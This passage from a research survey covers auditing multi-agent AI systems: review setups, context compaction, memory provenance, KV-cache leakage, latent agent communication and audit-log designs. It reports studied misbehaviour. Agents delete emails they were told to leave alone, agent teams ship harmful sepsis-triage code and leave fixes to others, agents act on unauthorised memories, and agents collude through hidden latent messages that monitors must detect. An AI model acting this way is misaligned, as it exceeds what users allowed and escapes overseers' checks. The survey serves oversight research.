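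The traces suggest that the reason is how easily each task divides. A financial question splits into news, company filings and effects on operations, which agents can study separately. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. The teams still assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the object, although only the third had useful work to do.

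The comparison has some weaknesses. The isolated teams' answers were joined without being compared, which may explain some of their deficit. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The teams that communicated did so by message, so the experiment did not test Yan's advice to share full traces.

### Tasks that go better with a clean context

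By April 2026 Cognition had changed its position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that several agents can work well on one task as long as only one of them writes, while the others advise or criticize. Cognition also runs larger teams, in which a manager agent divides a task among child agents, but this took more work than the company expected. Manager agents wrongly assumed that their children shared their state, and children did not pass discoveries on to their siblings unless Cognition's engineers arranged it.

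The most surprising pattern that worked is a review agent that starts with a clean context and reads only the finished change. Cognition reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin writes, and that about 58% of them are severe. The company gives no false-alarm rate and no comparable figures for a reviewer that had seen Devin's history. The results are therefore better evidence for having a reviewer than for giving it a clean context.

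Yan offers two explanations. The first is that a reviewer without the instructions has to reason backwards from the code, and may question an insecure design that the user asked for. The second is that models make worse decisions as their contexts grow, and the reviewer's context is short, whereas the coding agent's may contain hours of commands and failed attempts. Devin still needs its own history afterwards to reject findings that go against the user's wishes or fall outside the task.

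*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the idea on 30 programs, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. The score, F1, combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct.

| What the reviewer had in its context | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work | 28.6% |
| The full history | 27.1% |
| The original prompt and the finished work | 23.8% |
| The full history and a first review | 21.7% |

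Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. Hiding the history from a reviewer therefore did no measurable harm, but its benefit over a single ordinary review is unproven. Extra material can also worsen the results of a reviewer that never saw the history. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), adding related code found by keyword search to the prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 from 14.46% to 9.98%.

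Separation matters more for an agent that directs several others. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026) reports that a lead agent answered its agents' questions more accurately when the system isolated the context of the agent it was dealing with. Accuracy rose by 36.7 percentage points with three agents and 69.0 with ten. Those agents followed scripts, but isolation also helped in tests with real agents. When the lead agent could see every agent's history, it presumably had trouble telling which details belonged to which agent.

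A full trace can hurt the work of even an agent that has to continue from it. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a loss of quality when one model takes over another's unedited trace. Telling the new model about the switch reduced the loss only a little.

However, Cognition does give the full history to another helper, a stronger model that a coding model can consult when it gets stuck. Yan found it best to send this adviser the entire context, since a selection might omit something it needs. Unlike the reviewer, which judges a finished product, the adviser has to help the same work continue.

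### Why a group chat did not restore careful behaviour

Teams can also be less careful than single agents, even when both use the same model and have the same goals. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

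Programs built by a team of one manager and eight programmers missed many more cases than programs built by one agent. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6. With two less capable models, the gap was at most about 5 points.

Missing information does not explain this well, because the agents knew both goals and shared one workspace, where any of them could run the program. They tested the complete program less often than a single agent did, and when they found it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for testing, discovery of the harm and attempted repairs, only 4 points of that advantage remained.

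A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview but was unreliable overall, and its average gain of 12.5 points was not statistically significant. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 26.4 points. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote and shared with everyone, which raised the score by 31.8 points. The specification alone raised it by 15.2 points. It did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made their separate decisions more cautious.

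The result was less clear on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The gaps there ranged from 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of them. All the models were Anthropic's. Still, giving the sepsis teams access to an audit trail would probably have changed little, since they could already find the problem but often left it to others.

### How much history each task needs

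Seeing other agents' histories can make an agent worse at two tasks, reviewing and directing. A reviewer needs only the finished work and perhaps the user's requirements, and a lead agent needs one agent's context at a time.

Agents working on separate searches, analyses or well-defined subtasks need to share only their results. In *RobotUse* (2026), a robot-control system that delegated steps to subagents completed 54 of 120 trials, compared with 49 for a single agent that kept everything in one conversation. The difference is too small to show that delegation was better, but the subagents used about a fifth of the tokens.

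Shared history matters most when one agent continues another's unfinished work, or when several agents change things that depend on each other. In the second case, letting only one agent make the changes avoids much of the problem. For hand-offs, *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the history helps. Six models took over 739 synthetic tasks, such as a customer order on which the previous agent had already updated the address. Each model received the most recent part of the transcript, structured notes of the same length, or the full history. The notes listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

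GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 44.7% of tasks with the recent transcript, 52.1% with the notes and 57.9% with the full history. These three conditions ranked in the same order for the other five models. Depending on the model, the notes gave between 53% and 83% of the full history's improvement over the recent transcript.

A team that cannot read its audit trail could therefore keep more than half of that benefit by maintaining good working notes. The figures may overstate the value of history for ordinary work, because Li and colleagues selected tasks that an agent could not complete without it. They may also understate the value of notes, because an older model, GPT-4.1, wrote the notes.

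## How shared context obscures who contributed what

Notes that help the next agent continue a task can still be poor evidence of who contributed what. Agents and harnesses repeatedly rewrite shared notes to keep them short and current, and different histories can lead to the same text. An auditor who has only the rewritten text cannot tell which history produced it. Five common operations cause this problem.

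| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | What an auditor can no longer tell from the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | A long history of instructions, results and errors | A short account of the task | Whether anyone ever stated a missing condition, and what removed it |
| Merging memories | Statements from the user, agents, tools and outsiders | One stored fact or rule | Who made the statement and what it could authorise |
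| Overwriting | An old entry and its replacement | The replacement | What an agent that acted earlier had read |
| Paraphrasing | One agent's text | Another agent's version of it | Which agent introduced a claim or an error |
| Incomplete rollback | A history with a rejected part | A clean transcript and leftover model state | Whether the rejected part influenced a later decision |

An audit trail can preserve the link between content and its contributors if it records each operation's inputs as well as its outputs. According to Shah and Kathrotia, common tracing formats record times, component roles and tool calls, but not what a summary dropped or which entries a merged memory came from.

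### Summaries that drop conditions

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that compaction keeps only 17% of user constraints. They studied "side constraints", instructions that limit how an agent may do a task without changing its goal, such as "approved suppliers only". For their ConPACT tests, they wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into 50 long histories from each of three sources: chats, tool-using agents and online research. In the standard test, the history was about 100,000 tokens long and the constraint came at the start. A compactor shortened the history, and a language model judged whether the constraint was still there.

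Retention varied widely around the average. A method that kept only the last five turns lost almost every constraint. GPT-5.4-mini, which summarised histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98% of constraints in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. More emphatic wording helped only a little. With one compactor, calling the constraint important and saying it applied to the whole session raised retention from 9.1% to 24.1%.

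The researchers stitched many of these histories together from separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat an old instruction as finished. But they also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of those.

Wang and colleagues then looked at what agents do after such a loss. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.

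However, missing instructions and violations do not always occur together. The summary lost the instruction in 75 sessions, but in 47 of those the agent deleted nothing. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between compaction deleting a rule and a model gradually neglecting a rule that is still in its long context. The two look alike from outside, so an auditor can tell them apart only by seeing the context the agent had when it acted.

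Ordinary performance figures are unlikely to reveal the loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet task scores barely changed when the researchers forced models with million-token contexts to compact early. Saving the earlier context to a file did not consistently beat an ordinary summary. That result is weak evidence against giving agents the full history, because scores had barely fallen and so had little room to improve.

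Repeated summarization makes it harder to tell when information was lost. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and several other coding agents build each summary on the previous one, so each pass can lose more information but can't restore what is already gone. If a condition is missing from the third summary, any of the three passes may have removed it.

### Merged memories that gain authority

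Long-term memory systems turn conversations into short facts, preferences and rules that agents can use in later tasks. Suppose the invoice in the invented payment contains the sentence "We are an approved supplier", and the memory system stores "The supplier is approved." It would have stored the same sentence if the user had said so. In symbols,

$$C(H^+) = C(H^-) = m,$$

where $C$ is the memory system, $H^+$ is a history in which the user makes the statement, $H^-$ is one in which an outsider makes it, and $m$ is the stored memory. A payment agent that reads $m$ cannot tell the two histories apart, and neither can an auditor.

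Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this "authority collapse". A memory gains false authority when

$$\hat{\Pi}(m) \nsubseteq \Pi(\ell),$$

which means that the uses the memory appears to permit, $\hat{\Pi}(m)$, go beyond those that its true source permits, $\Pi(\ell)$. The claim itself may be true. An invoice can correctly describe the supplier as approved and still have no power to authorise a payment.

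To measure the problem, the researchers built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one conversation and from another source, such as a document or the assistant's own suggestion, in the other. They tested seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from existing systems such as Mem0 and Letta. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one avoided it only by storing none of the claims that lacked the user's authority.

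The figure of 48 out of 49 counts every combination that failed at least once in 350 cases, so it doesn't measure how often failures occurred. The average failure rate was only 17.8%, mainly because the systems stored nothing about 74% of the unauthorised claims. When they did store a claim, it gained false authority about two-thirds of the time. Telling the systems to keep the claim raised the failure rate to 55.8%, and also telling them to preserve its source lowered it to 9.9%.

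In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues gave agents the stored claim without its source. The agents took a prohibited action in 50.3% of cases and took the same action in 49.4% of the matching cases where the user had authorised it, so authorisation made almost no difference. Naming the source in the text of the memory reduced prohibited actions only to 40.5%, while separate authority labels worked much better. The rates depend on a strict policy under which nothing from a tool counts as authorised. A company that trusted its own supplier database would count fewer failures.

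### Overwritten entries and retold claims

An auditor can't tell from an overwritten record what was true at the time of an action. If the approved list holds only current values and the company adds the supplier to it the day after the payment, an auditor who checks the list later will find an approved supplier and no violation.

Keeping every old entry would help the auditor but can harm the agents. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which agents with an append-only memory did worse than agents with no memory after earlier facts had reversed. Revoking contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. A store could therefore keep revoked entries for the auditor but hide them from the agents.

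Paraphrasing can add a claim as well as lose one. If a research agent wrote down a supplier's name and an amount, and a coordinating agent retold this as "an invoice for 18,400 euros is ready for payment", the new wording would imply an approval that nobody gave. A memory system that later extracted facts from that text would store the approval as one of them.

By the end of a task, several agents' contributions may form one continuous text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes implicit execution tracing for such texts. This method identifies which agent wrote the words but not which agent first made the claim, so it would presumably attribute a paraphrased claim to the agent that paraphrased it.

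### Tracing the lost condition

Suppose an auditor of the invented payment has only the shared notes from when the money was sent. The notes contain the limit of 20,000 euros but no condition about suppliers. At least four sequences of events could have produced these notes, and each puts the fault in a different place.

| Possible history | Where the fault would be | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
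| The user never set the condition | The instruction | The user's original message |
| The user set it and later withdrew it | The change of instruction | All later messages from the user |
| An agent deleted it from the notes | That agent | Every edit to the notes, with its author |
| The summary dropped it | The harness and its summarising model | The notes before and after the summary |

In the invented case, only the last history fits all four records. The search would take patience. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three early automated methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of failed multi-agent runs.

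The payment agent might have paid even if it had seen the three words, since the email experiment suggests that some agents break a rule they can see. An auditor could estimate how likely the agent was to obey by running it many times with the three words restored and counting the payments, but this would not prove what the agent would have done that day.

### Rejected work that still influences a decision

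An agent normally works only from the text in its context, so a log of that text should contain everything that could have influenced it. Incomplete rollback is an exception. When a model processes text, the server stores intermediate results in a key-value cache (KV cache) to avoid processing the same text again. If an application rejects a step and deletes it from the transcript, the server may still hold the cache computed from the deleted text. In that case, the model continues from the old cache on the next request, even though the request doesn't include the deleted text.

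Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether a deleted step could still influence an agent through its cache, using seven open-weight models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. The application rejected and deleted a step that mentioned one recipient, and the agent then had to send a sensitive document to a different, approved recipient. Across 63 cases, the researchers varied where the mention came from and how forcefully it was worded. The agent sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with a cache rebuilt from the remaining transcript.

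The evidence that the cache caused these errors is strong. The agent received the same final request with either cache, and in all 63 cases that request did not contain the wrong recipient's name. When the researchers replaced only that name in the rejected text with neutral words of the same length, all 25 errors disappeared. Even a neutral mention of the name, with no instruction to use that recipient, caused errors in 7 of 21 cases.

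The result is weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. Three models accounted for 24 of the 25 errors, and three others made none. The problem also occurs only when a server keeps a session's cache after the application deletes part of the transcript. Caches that reuse only text present in the new request are safe, but Zhang and Yang could not determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave.

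Even if a text log of such a case is complete and unaltered, the request that led to the error may not contain the cause. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record which server cache belongs to each restored transcript, or note that the provider does not disclose this. An auditor who found a mismatch would at least know that the request is not the whole context.

### Agents that exchange internal state

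Some researchers let agents share this kind of hidden state by design. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn. A language model normally picks a token at each step and reads it back in. In LatentMAS, each agent instead feeds back the list of numbers from its last layer, for up to 80 steps. The software then copies the agent's KV cache to the next agent, and only the solver writes text.

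Agents in LatentMAS can use one another's caches because they are all copies of one model. Cache-to-Cache adds a trained component that blends the sender's cache with the receiver's, according to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026). *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) connects different models with a learned transformation.

The attraction is speed and detail. Compared with teams that write to each other, LatentMAS produced 71–84% fewer output tokens and ran about four times faster. Its accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than a single agent's, but on average only 2.8% higher than that of text-based teams that also worked in sequence. Zou and colleagues calculate that one internal step can carry as much information as roughly 236 to 471 tokens of text, depending on the model's size. This theoretical capacity depends on an assumption about how models represent concepts, and the receiving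 agent may use little of it.

A text log of such a team can contain the question, each agent's instructions, the final answer, and a record of which agent sent state to which, when, and with what fingerprint. It cannot contain what the planner communicated to the critic, because that was never expressed as text. If the agents in the payment case worked this way, the log would show the invoice they received and the transfer they made, but not what they communicated to each other in between.

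Researchers have begun to test ways of auditing these exchanges. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) used fingerprints to accept all 774 intact transfers and reject all 295 altered ones. The state took up about 279 megabytes per question, roughly half a million times the size of a 512-byte audit record, and a person could not read it. A matching fingerprint also cannot show that the state agrees with any text sent alongside it.

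Another approach is to replace the state and check whether the answer changes. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the sender four invented pairings of nonsense words and asked the receiver about one of them. The main model tested answered every question correctly with the sender's cache, but scored only 23–25%, about chance for four options, with a cache that held irrelevant pairings. When it received a cache from another question, its answer matched that question's pairings about 64% of the time, so the receiver was using the cache's contents.

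The content mattered much less on standard maths and science tests, which the receiver could solve alone. Swapping in another question's cache changed the main model family's accuracy by less than 2.8 points. On medical exam questions, a blank cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Having some cache helped the receiver, but its information about the question apparently did not. The same method showed only partial transfer of content in a system called KVComm, and none in Cache-to-Cache.

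Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, show how misleading overall accuracy can be. For one model on school maths problems, they split the effect of the hidden message, in percentage points, into

$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17.$$

A message from a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and content about the right problem added 5.17. An auditor who saw only the net loss of 1 point would conclude that the message had little effect.

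Substitution tests can show that one agent's state influenced another's answer, but they do not translate the state into words. They also work only if someone stored the state and can run the same model again. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) came closest to an audit trail in *Beyond the Transcript*. In a simulated auction, they stored hidden messages beside the public bids that followed, which usually let a monitor detect collusion the researchers had planted. None of these auditing tests used a model with more than about 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on the largest models.

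*Beyond tokens* recommends that systems that cross organisational boundaries send a short readable message with the hidden state and bind the two cryptographically. The auditor could then read the message, but someone would still have to check that it describes the state accurately.

### When a complete log may not be enough

*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people work together through AI agents, even a record of every word may leave some questions open. If one colleague asks an agent to tidy the group's notes, the agent may restructure the argument and shift credit for its main idea. A log can show both versions of the notes, but not whether the person who accepted the new version had understood it or could defend it.

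A proposed workshop exercise is designed to demonstrate the problem. Groups of four or five people receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of all interactions with agents. They have 30 minutes to work out who had the central idea, whose position won a disagreement, which contributions survived the agents' rewriting, and who should answer for the report if its main claim is wrong. The organisers expect that participants will be unable to answer these questions definitively from the log, but this is a prediction rather than an experimental result, and the organisers will construct the materials themselves.

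The argument is still plausible for ideas that take shape during an exchange. Imteyaz and colleagues cite research in which workers often misremembered whether they or an AI had produced content, especially when they had alternated with the AI. In such cases the missing information may never have existed, so better logging could not recover it. The payment case is easier because the rule about suppliers had one author and disappeared at one step. If the user and an agent had instead worked it out over several drafts, an auditor with a log of every draft might still be unable to say whose rule it was.

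## A protected record beside a shared workspace

A designer can give agents a shared workspace and keep a separate, protected record for auditors. The harness adds an entry to the record at every step, and nobody can change the entries afterwards. In the workspace, agents can correct, reorganise and delete text as they work together on the task.

### The blackboard in early AI

The shared workspace is much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes how the program combined independent programs called knowledge sources. One divided the sound into segments, others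 proposed syllables and words, and others checked the grammar.

These programs communicated only through a shared database, the blackboard, where any of them could record a hypothesis, such as a word the speaker might have said at a certain moment, or modify an existing one. A monitor detected each change and queued the programs that could build on it, and a scheduler ran the most promising one next. Developers could therefore add or replace one program without rewriting the others. The approach spread to other problems, such as interpreting images and protein crystals. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces its history and describes the systems that shaped it.

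The blackboard kept some provenance by linking each hypothesis to the earlier ones that had suggested it. But most knowledge sources kept their intermediate results in private data structures, and Erman and colleagues report that attempts to move this work onto the blackboard either failed completely or made the system intolerably slow. Agents built on language models similarly do most of their work in their own contexts and share only some of the results. A blackboard is therefore a poor audit trail, and a designer who wants a full record has to collect it some other way.

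### AISAC's trace and blackboard

Bhattacharya and Som revived the blackboard for AISAC, the assistant for scientists at Argonne National Laboratory. AISAC's agents can leave partial results on the blackboard and read only what they need, instead of sending messages that lengthen one another's contexts.

The blackboard is a database of named slots, each belonging to one user and one task. An agent can read or search a slot, overwrite it, append to it, or patch part of it. For example, several agents might each append a section to the same report. The database handles simultaneous writes to a slot one at a time, but a later write can still replace an earlier one, so Bhattacharya and Som recommend appending or patching when several agents contribute. Every write includes its author and the time.

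The trace is a separate, append-only store, and all entries reach it through a single path in the runtime. The runtime records every delegation, tool call, retrieval result and change of active agent before it lets the next action proceed, so a crash should leave at most the step in progress unrecorded. Each entry includes the agent's identity and role, its depth in the chain of delegation, the model service it used and its context budget.

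AISAC also limits which agents can call tools. Planning agents cannot, whatever their output contains, because the software gives them no way to do it. They have to delegate to "helper" agents, whose calls all pass through the recording path. A developer who adds a new agent gets the same recording without writing code for it.

These arrangements protect the trace from the agents, but not from an operator who can edit the database. Protecting it from the operator would require a hash chain and an outside witness.

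### How complete the separation is

AISAC never puts the detailed trace back into prompts, but agents still receive some of the same information. For example, the stated reason for each tool call or delegation stays in the agent's conversation as well as in the trace that auditors read. Bhattacharya and Som intended this, because they expect an agent to act more coherently over a series of tool calls if it has committed to a stated reason.

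Other information passes between steps and between tasks. AISAC's router, the agent that receives each request, selects earlier dialogue turns to include in the context. Agents can save notes for later sessions, and the runtime automatically inserts a record of the user's preferences. A scientist who spots a problem in the live trace can send a note to the active agent without stopping it.

AISAC still satisfies read isolation in the narrow sense, but planted instructions can spread. An agent can pass on a malicious sentence from a web page by copying it into a slot or a saved note, without anyone opening the trace.

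Scientists at Argonne already use AISAC for work on combustion, materials and the safety of energy processes, but it has not yet been fully evaluated. Bhattacharya and Som plan to measure task success, use of evidence, speed and time saved for users, but these measures would not show whether the trace is complete. They also describe the trace as suitable for replay, but this applies mainly to searches and tool calls. The model's output may differ on replay unless the operator has fixed its version and random settings, which is optional in AISAC.

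### Agents that can read their own history

*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) divides the stores differently. Before each run, the harness creates a "contract" that lists the permitted inputs, actions, limits and software versions. Agent memory has two parts, one visible to agents and one managed by the system.

The system-managed part contains only settings, such as how to compress a context and where to store data. Agents can see the part that holds the history, which includes inputs, outputs, errors, tool traces and pointers to evidence. The design therefore has much less read isolation than AISAC.

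Agents still have only limited access to one another's memories. An agent first searches the descriptions it has permission to see, then follows recorded links between entries, and finally opens the original record. A summary can help the agent find the original but does not replace it. When the harness compacts a context, it archives the originals it retains and leaves a pointer to them, subject to privacy and deletion rules. An agent with permission may therefore still be able to find a condition that a summary left out.

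The trace gives the auditor separate records of what the planning model proposed, what passed the harness's checks and what ran. The fields of the Agent Flight Recorder make a similar distinction.

To find gaps in the trace, Liu and colleagues would compare it with an independent list of events, as *Mandato* also proposes, and they turn the result into a rate. Let $N$ be the number of events on that list, $M$ the number missing from the trace, and $X$ the number of violations among the events that the trace does contain. The worst-case rate of violations is then

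$$\frac{X + M}{N},$$

which counts every missing event as a violation. Suppose a bank lists 200 transfers and the trace contains 196 of them, one of which broke a rule. The trace alone suggests a violation rate of about 0.5%, but the worst case is 5 in 200, or 2.5%. Testers would also plant known violations to see how many the monitor catches.

Nobody has yet built the complete runtime. Liu and colleagues tested a small model of its rules for reading data. The model gave the specified answer in all 1,024 combinations of ten possible faults and passed five other checks, including refusing a read after someone had withdrawn permission. The test involved no language model and no memory sharing between agents, so it provides no evidence that agents would find the right record or work better after reading it.

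### A ledger with a single writer

Agentic Redux, the June 2026 design in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, also puts the workspace under central control. A supervising "meta-agent" holds the full task state and gives each agent only the part its role requires. Agents can only propose changes, even to their own part. The meta-agent decides on each proposal by running a fixed checklist of rules, which doesn't require a language model.

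In the paper's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either payment alone is within the budget, but together they exceed it, and agents that see only their own slices could make both at once. The meta-agent takes one proposal at a time. It calculates the resulting state, tests it against each rule in order, and stops at the first failure. If it has already approved the $45,000, it will refuse the $60,000.

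Each entry the meta-agent writes to the ledger records the time, the proposed action and whether the action was approved, rejected or referred to a person. If a rule check failed, the entry also records which rule and why.

The ledger is separate from the task state, and agents receive only slices of that state, so in the formal model no agent can read or write the ledger. Agents also cannot message one another. One agent learns of another's work only when an approved change alters something both can see.

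*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* proves that every decision is recorded and that, if the system starts in a valid state, the agents can never bring it into one that breaks a rule. The proofs cover the formal model, but not the harness, faulty rules or the confidentiality of the ledger. An auditor may still not be able to tell why an agent made a proposal. The auditor could work out which slice the agent had seen, but the ledger entry doesn't contain the model's prompt, its reply or the results of its tools, so the harness would have to record those separately.

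Involving people adds a second writer to the record. In both of the paper's working examples, billing for drug tests and disclosure of security flaws, a human "counselor" decides on the proposals that the meta-agent refers. The counselor may approve a change that breaks a rule but must log the decision in the same format. The proofs assume that all other activity stops until the counselor decides, so that the decision rests on the current state. That pause may suit a medical decision about one patient, but it would delay a team that handles many tasks at once.

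### The payment under each design

The three designs offer different chances to stop the invented payment, and they leave the auditor with different evidence.

| Design | What could stop the payment | What the auditor could recover |
|---|---|---|
| AISAC | A person who notices the missing words in the live trace and sends the agent a note | The recorded steps, including the summary if the runtime logs its text |
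| Contract-centred runtime | A payment agent that follows the pointer from the summary to the user's instruction | The archived instruction, and what the system proposed, accepted and executed |
| Agentic Redux | A rule that every payment must go to an approved supplier | The proposal, the decision and any rule that failed |

Suppose the team keeps the user's instruction in an AISAC slot, and a summariser overwrites it with a version that lacks "approved suppliers only". The slot now records the summariser as author and the time of its write, but not the old text. The workspace therefore needs a version history. It can keep every old version, or the trace can store the full text of every write so that an auditor can rebuild the slot from the log. The auditor also needs to know which version the payment agent read. If the agent read the slot a minute before the summariser changed it, the summary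 didn't cause any mistake in the payment.

The contract-centred runtime lets the payment agent recover the condition by opening the original. But the summary looks complete and the amount is below the limit, so the agent may not open it.

Agentic Redux does not depend on the payment agent's diligence. The meta-agent checks the task state, so a faulty summary in an agent's context cannot remove a rule. However, the designer fixes the rules before the run starts, so a condition the user adds later has an effect only if the state has a place to store it and an existing rule checks that place. If the designer had written only the 20,000-euro limit into the rules, the ledger would show a properly approved payment to the wrong supplier.

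Keeping the record away from agents also stops them from learning from it. An AISAC agent that meets a tool error cannot search the trace to see how another agent solved the same problem last week. It can learn of that solution only if the other agent saved a note. In the formal model of Agentic Redux, an agent may not even find out why its own proposal was rejected, because the rejection and its explanation go into the ledger and the agent's slice does not change. Unless the surrounding software passes the explanation on, the agent may make the same proposal again.

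## One log used as both record and shared state

A designer who wants agents to learn from the record can drop the separate workspace. The agents then add everything they do to one append-only log, and software computes their shared notes from it. The notes and the record can't become inconsistent, because only the log is stored permanently.

### Notes computed from events

Programmers call this approach event sourcing. Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, gives the classic description. The program stores every change as an event, in order, and never edits its current data directly. If $S_{n-1}$ is the state before event $e_n$, the state afterwards is

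$$S_n = \mathrm{apply}(S_{n-1}, e_n).$$

Applying all the events to an empty state $S_0$ gives the current state, and stopping early gives the state at a past moment. A bank balance is calculated from the account's entries in much the same way.

Five events are enough to rebuild the shared notes in the invented payment case.

| $n$ | Event $e_n$ | Actor | Shared notes afterwards, $S_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
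| 1 | Add the instruction | User | Limit 20,000 euros, approved suppliers only |
| 2 | Add the invoice | Research agent | Limit 20,000 euros, approved suppliers only; invoice for 18,400 euros |
| 3 | Replace the notes with a summary | Harness | Limit 20,000 euros; invoice for 18,400 euros |
| 4 | Mark the payment as requested | Payment agent | Limit 20,000 euros; invoice for 18,400 euros, payment requested |
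| 5 | Mark the invoice as paid | Harness | Limit 20,000 euros; invoice for 18,400 euros, paid |

An auditor who stops after event 3 recovers the notes as they were when the payment agent acted. Comparing them with the notes after event 2 shows the three missing words, and event 3 lists the harness as the actor.

Event 3 must contain the text of the summary. If it held only a command to summarise, rebuilding the notes would require calling the model again, and the model might write a different summary. Fowler describes the same problem with exchange rates. A program that replays a 5 December event on 20 December needs the rate from 5 December, so the component that contacts the outside service has to store the reply. That component must also not make real calls during a replay, or rebuilding the notes could pay the supplier the 18,400 euros a second time.

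Event sourcing also makes some omissions easier to notice. If a separate audit trail misses a change to the notes, the agents are unaffected. With event sourcing, a change missing from the log is also missing from the notes, so the agents' work suffers and somebody may investigate. An action outside the notes, such as a bank transfer, can still bypass the log and leave no entry. If nobody needs to compute anything from the history, a plain audit log takes less work, according to arc42's *event sourcing*, an entry in a guide to software quality.

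### ActiveGraph

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) applies event sourcing to everything a team of agents does. Yohei Nakajima is an investor who in 2023 created BabyAGI, an early agent that generated its own task list. In his newer system, ActiveGraph (May 2026), each event in the log has a type, a time, content, the actor that produced it and the earlier event that caused it, if any.

ActiveGraph uses these events to compute a graph of objects, such as companies, questions and claims, and the relations between them. Routines called behaviours run when particular changes occur in the graph. Some are ordinary code and others call a language model. Their results enter the log as new events, which change the graph and may trigger other behaviours. No agent instructs another. Nakajima sees this as a revival of the blackboard, with a complete history that the early blackboards didn't have.

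In the demonstration, behaviours research three companies for an investor. A planner reacts to the goal by adding a company to the graph. Another behaviour reacts to the company by adding research questions, and others look for documents, extract claims, detect contradictions and write a memo. The run used 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and produced 671 events, 93 objects and 76 relations. Someone who doubts a revenue figure in a memo can trace it to its source document and the model call that extracted it.

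The demonstration used stored responses in place of all live calls. It therefore tests whether the records link up correctly but does not assess the quality of the memos. Nakajima did not measure task performance and does not claim to have improved it.

In a later talk, *Active Graph Agent Runtime (BabyAGI 4)*, Nakajima (2026) reported a score of 85.6% on LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations. The system searched the logged messages and read the neighbours of each match. The talk does not include the full test settings or a comparison with a separate memory store, so the score shows only that a log can serve as memory.

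### Why an exact replay does not predict a live run

A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so ActiveGraph stores every response under a fingerprint of the full request. During a replay, the behaviours run again but receive the stored responses. A strict mode compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference.

The same method lets an investigator branch a run without repeating its earlier steps. A branch copies the log up to a chosen event and continues separately from there. If an investigator changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onwards have to be run again.

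The auditor of the invented payment could easily branch the log after event 2 and rerun the payment agent with the three missing words restored. But everything after the change would run live, so the outcome could differ between branches.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran programming agents 60,000 times on 500 tasks to measure how much live runs vary. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Scores still varied at temperature 0, the setting that in theory makes a model's output repeatable. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), repeated runs of clinical agents typically diverged at the first action in three of four test conditions.

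Nakajima has since qualified his claims. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) distinguishes seven possible meanings of a successful replay. The replay may reproduce the file byte for byte, the order of events, the computed state, the sequence of calls and actions, or the final decision. Success may also mean that the code can run again with no live calls, or that the outside world still matches the log. A system can achieve some of these without the others.

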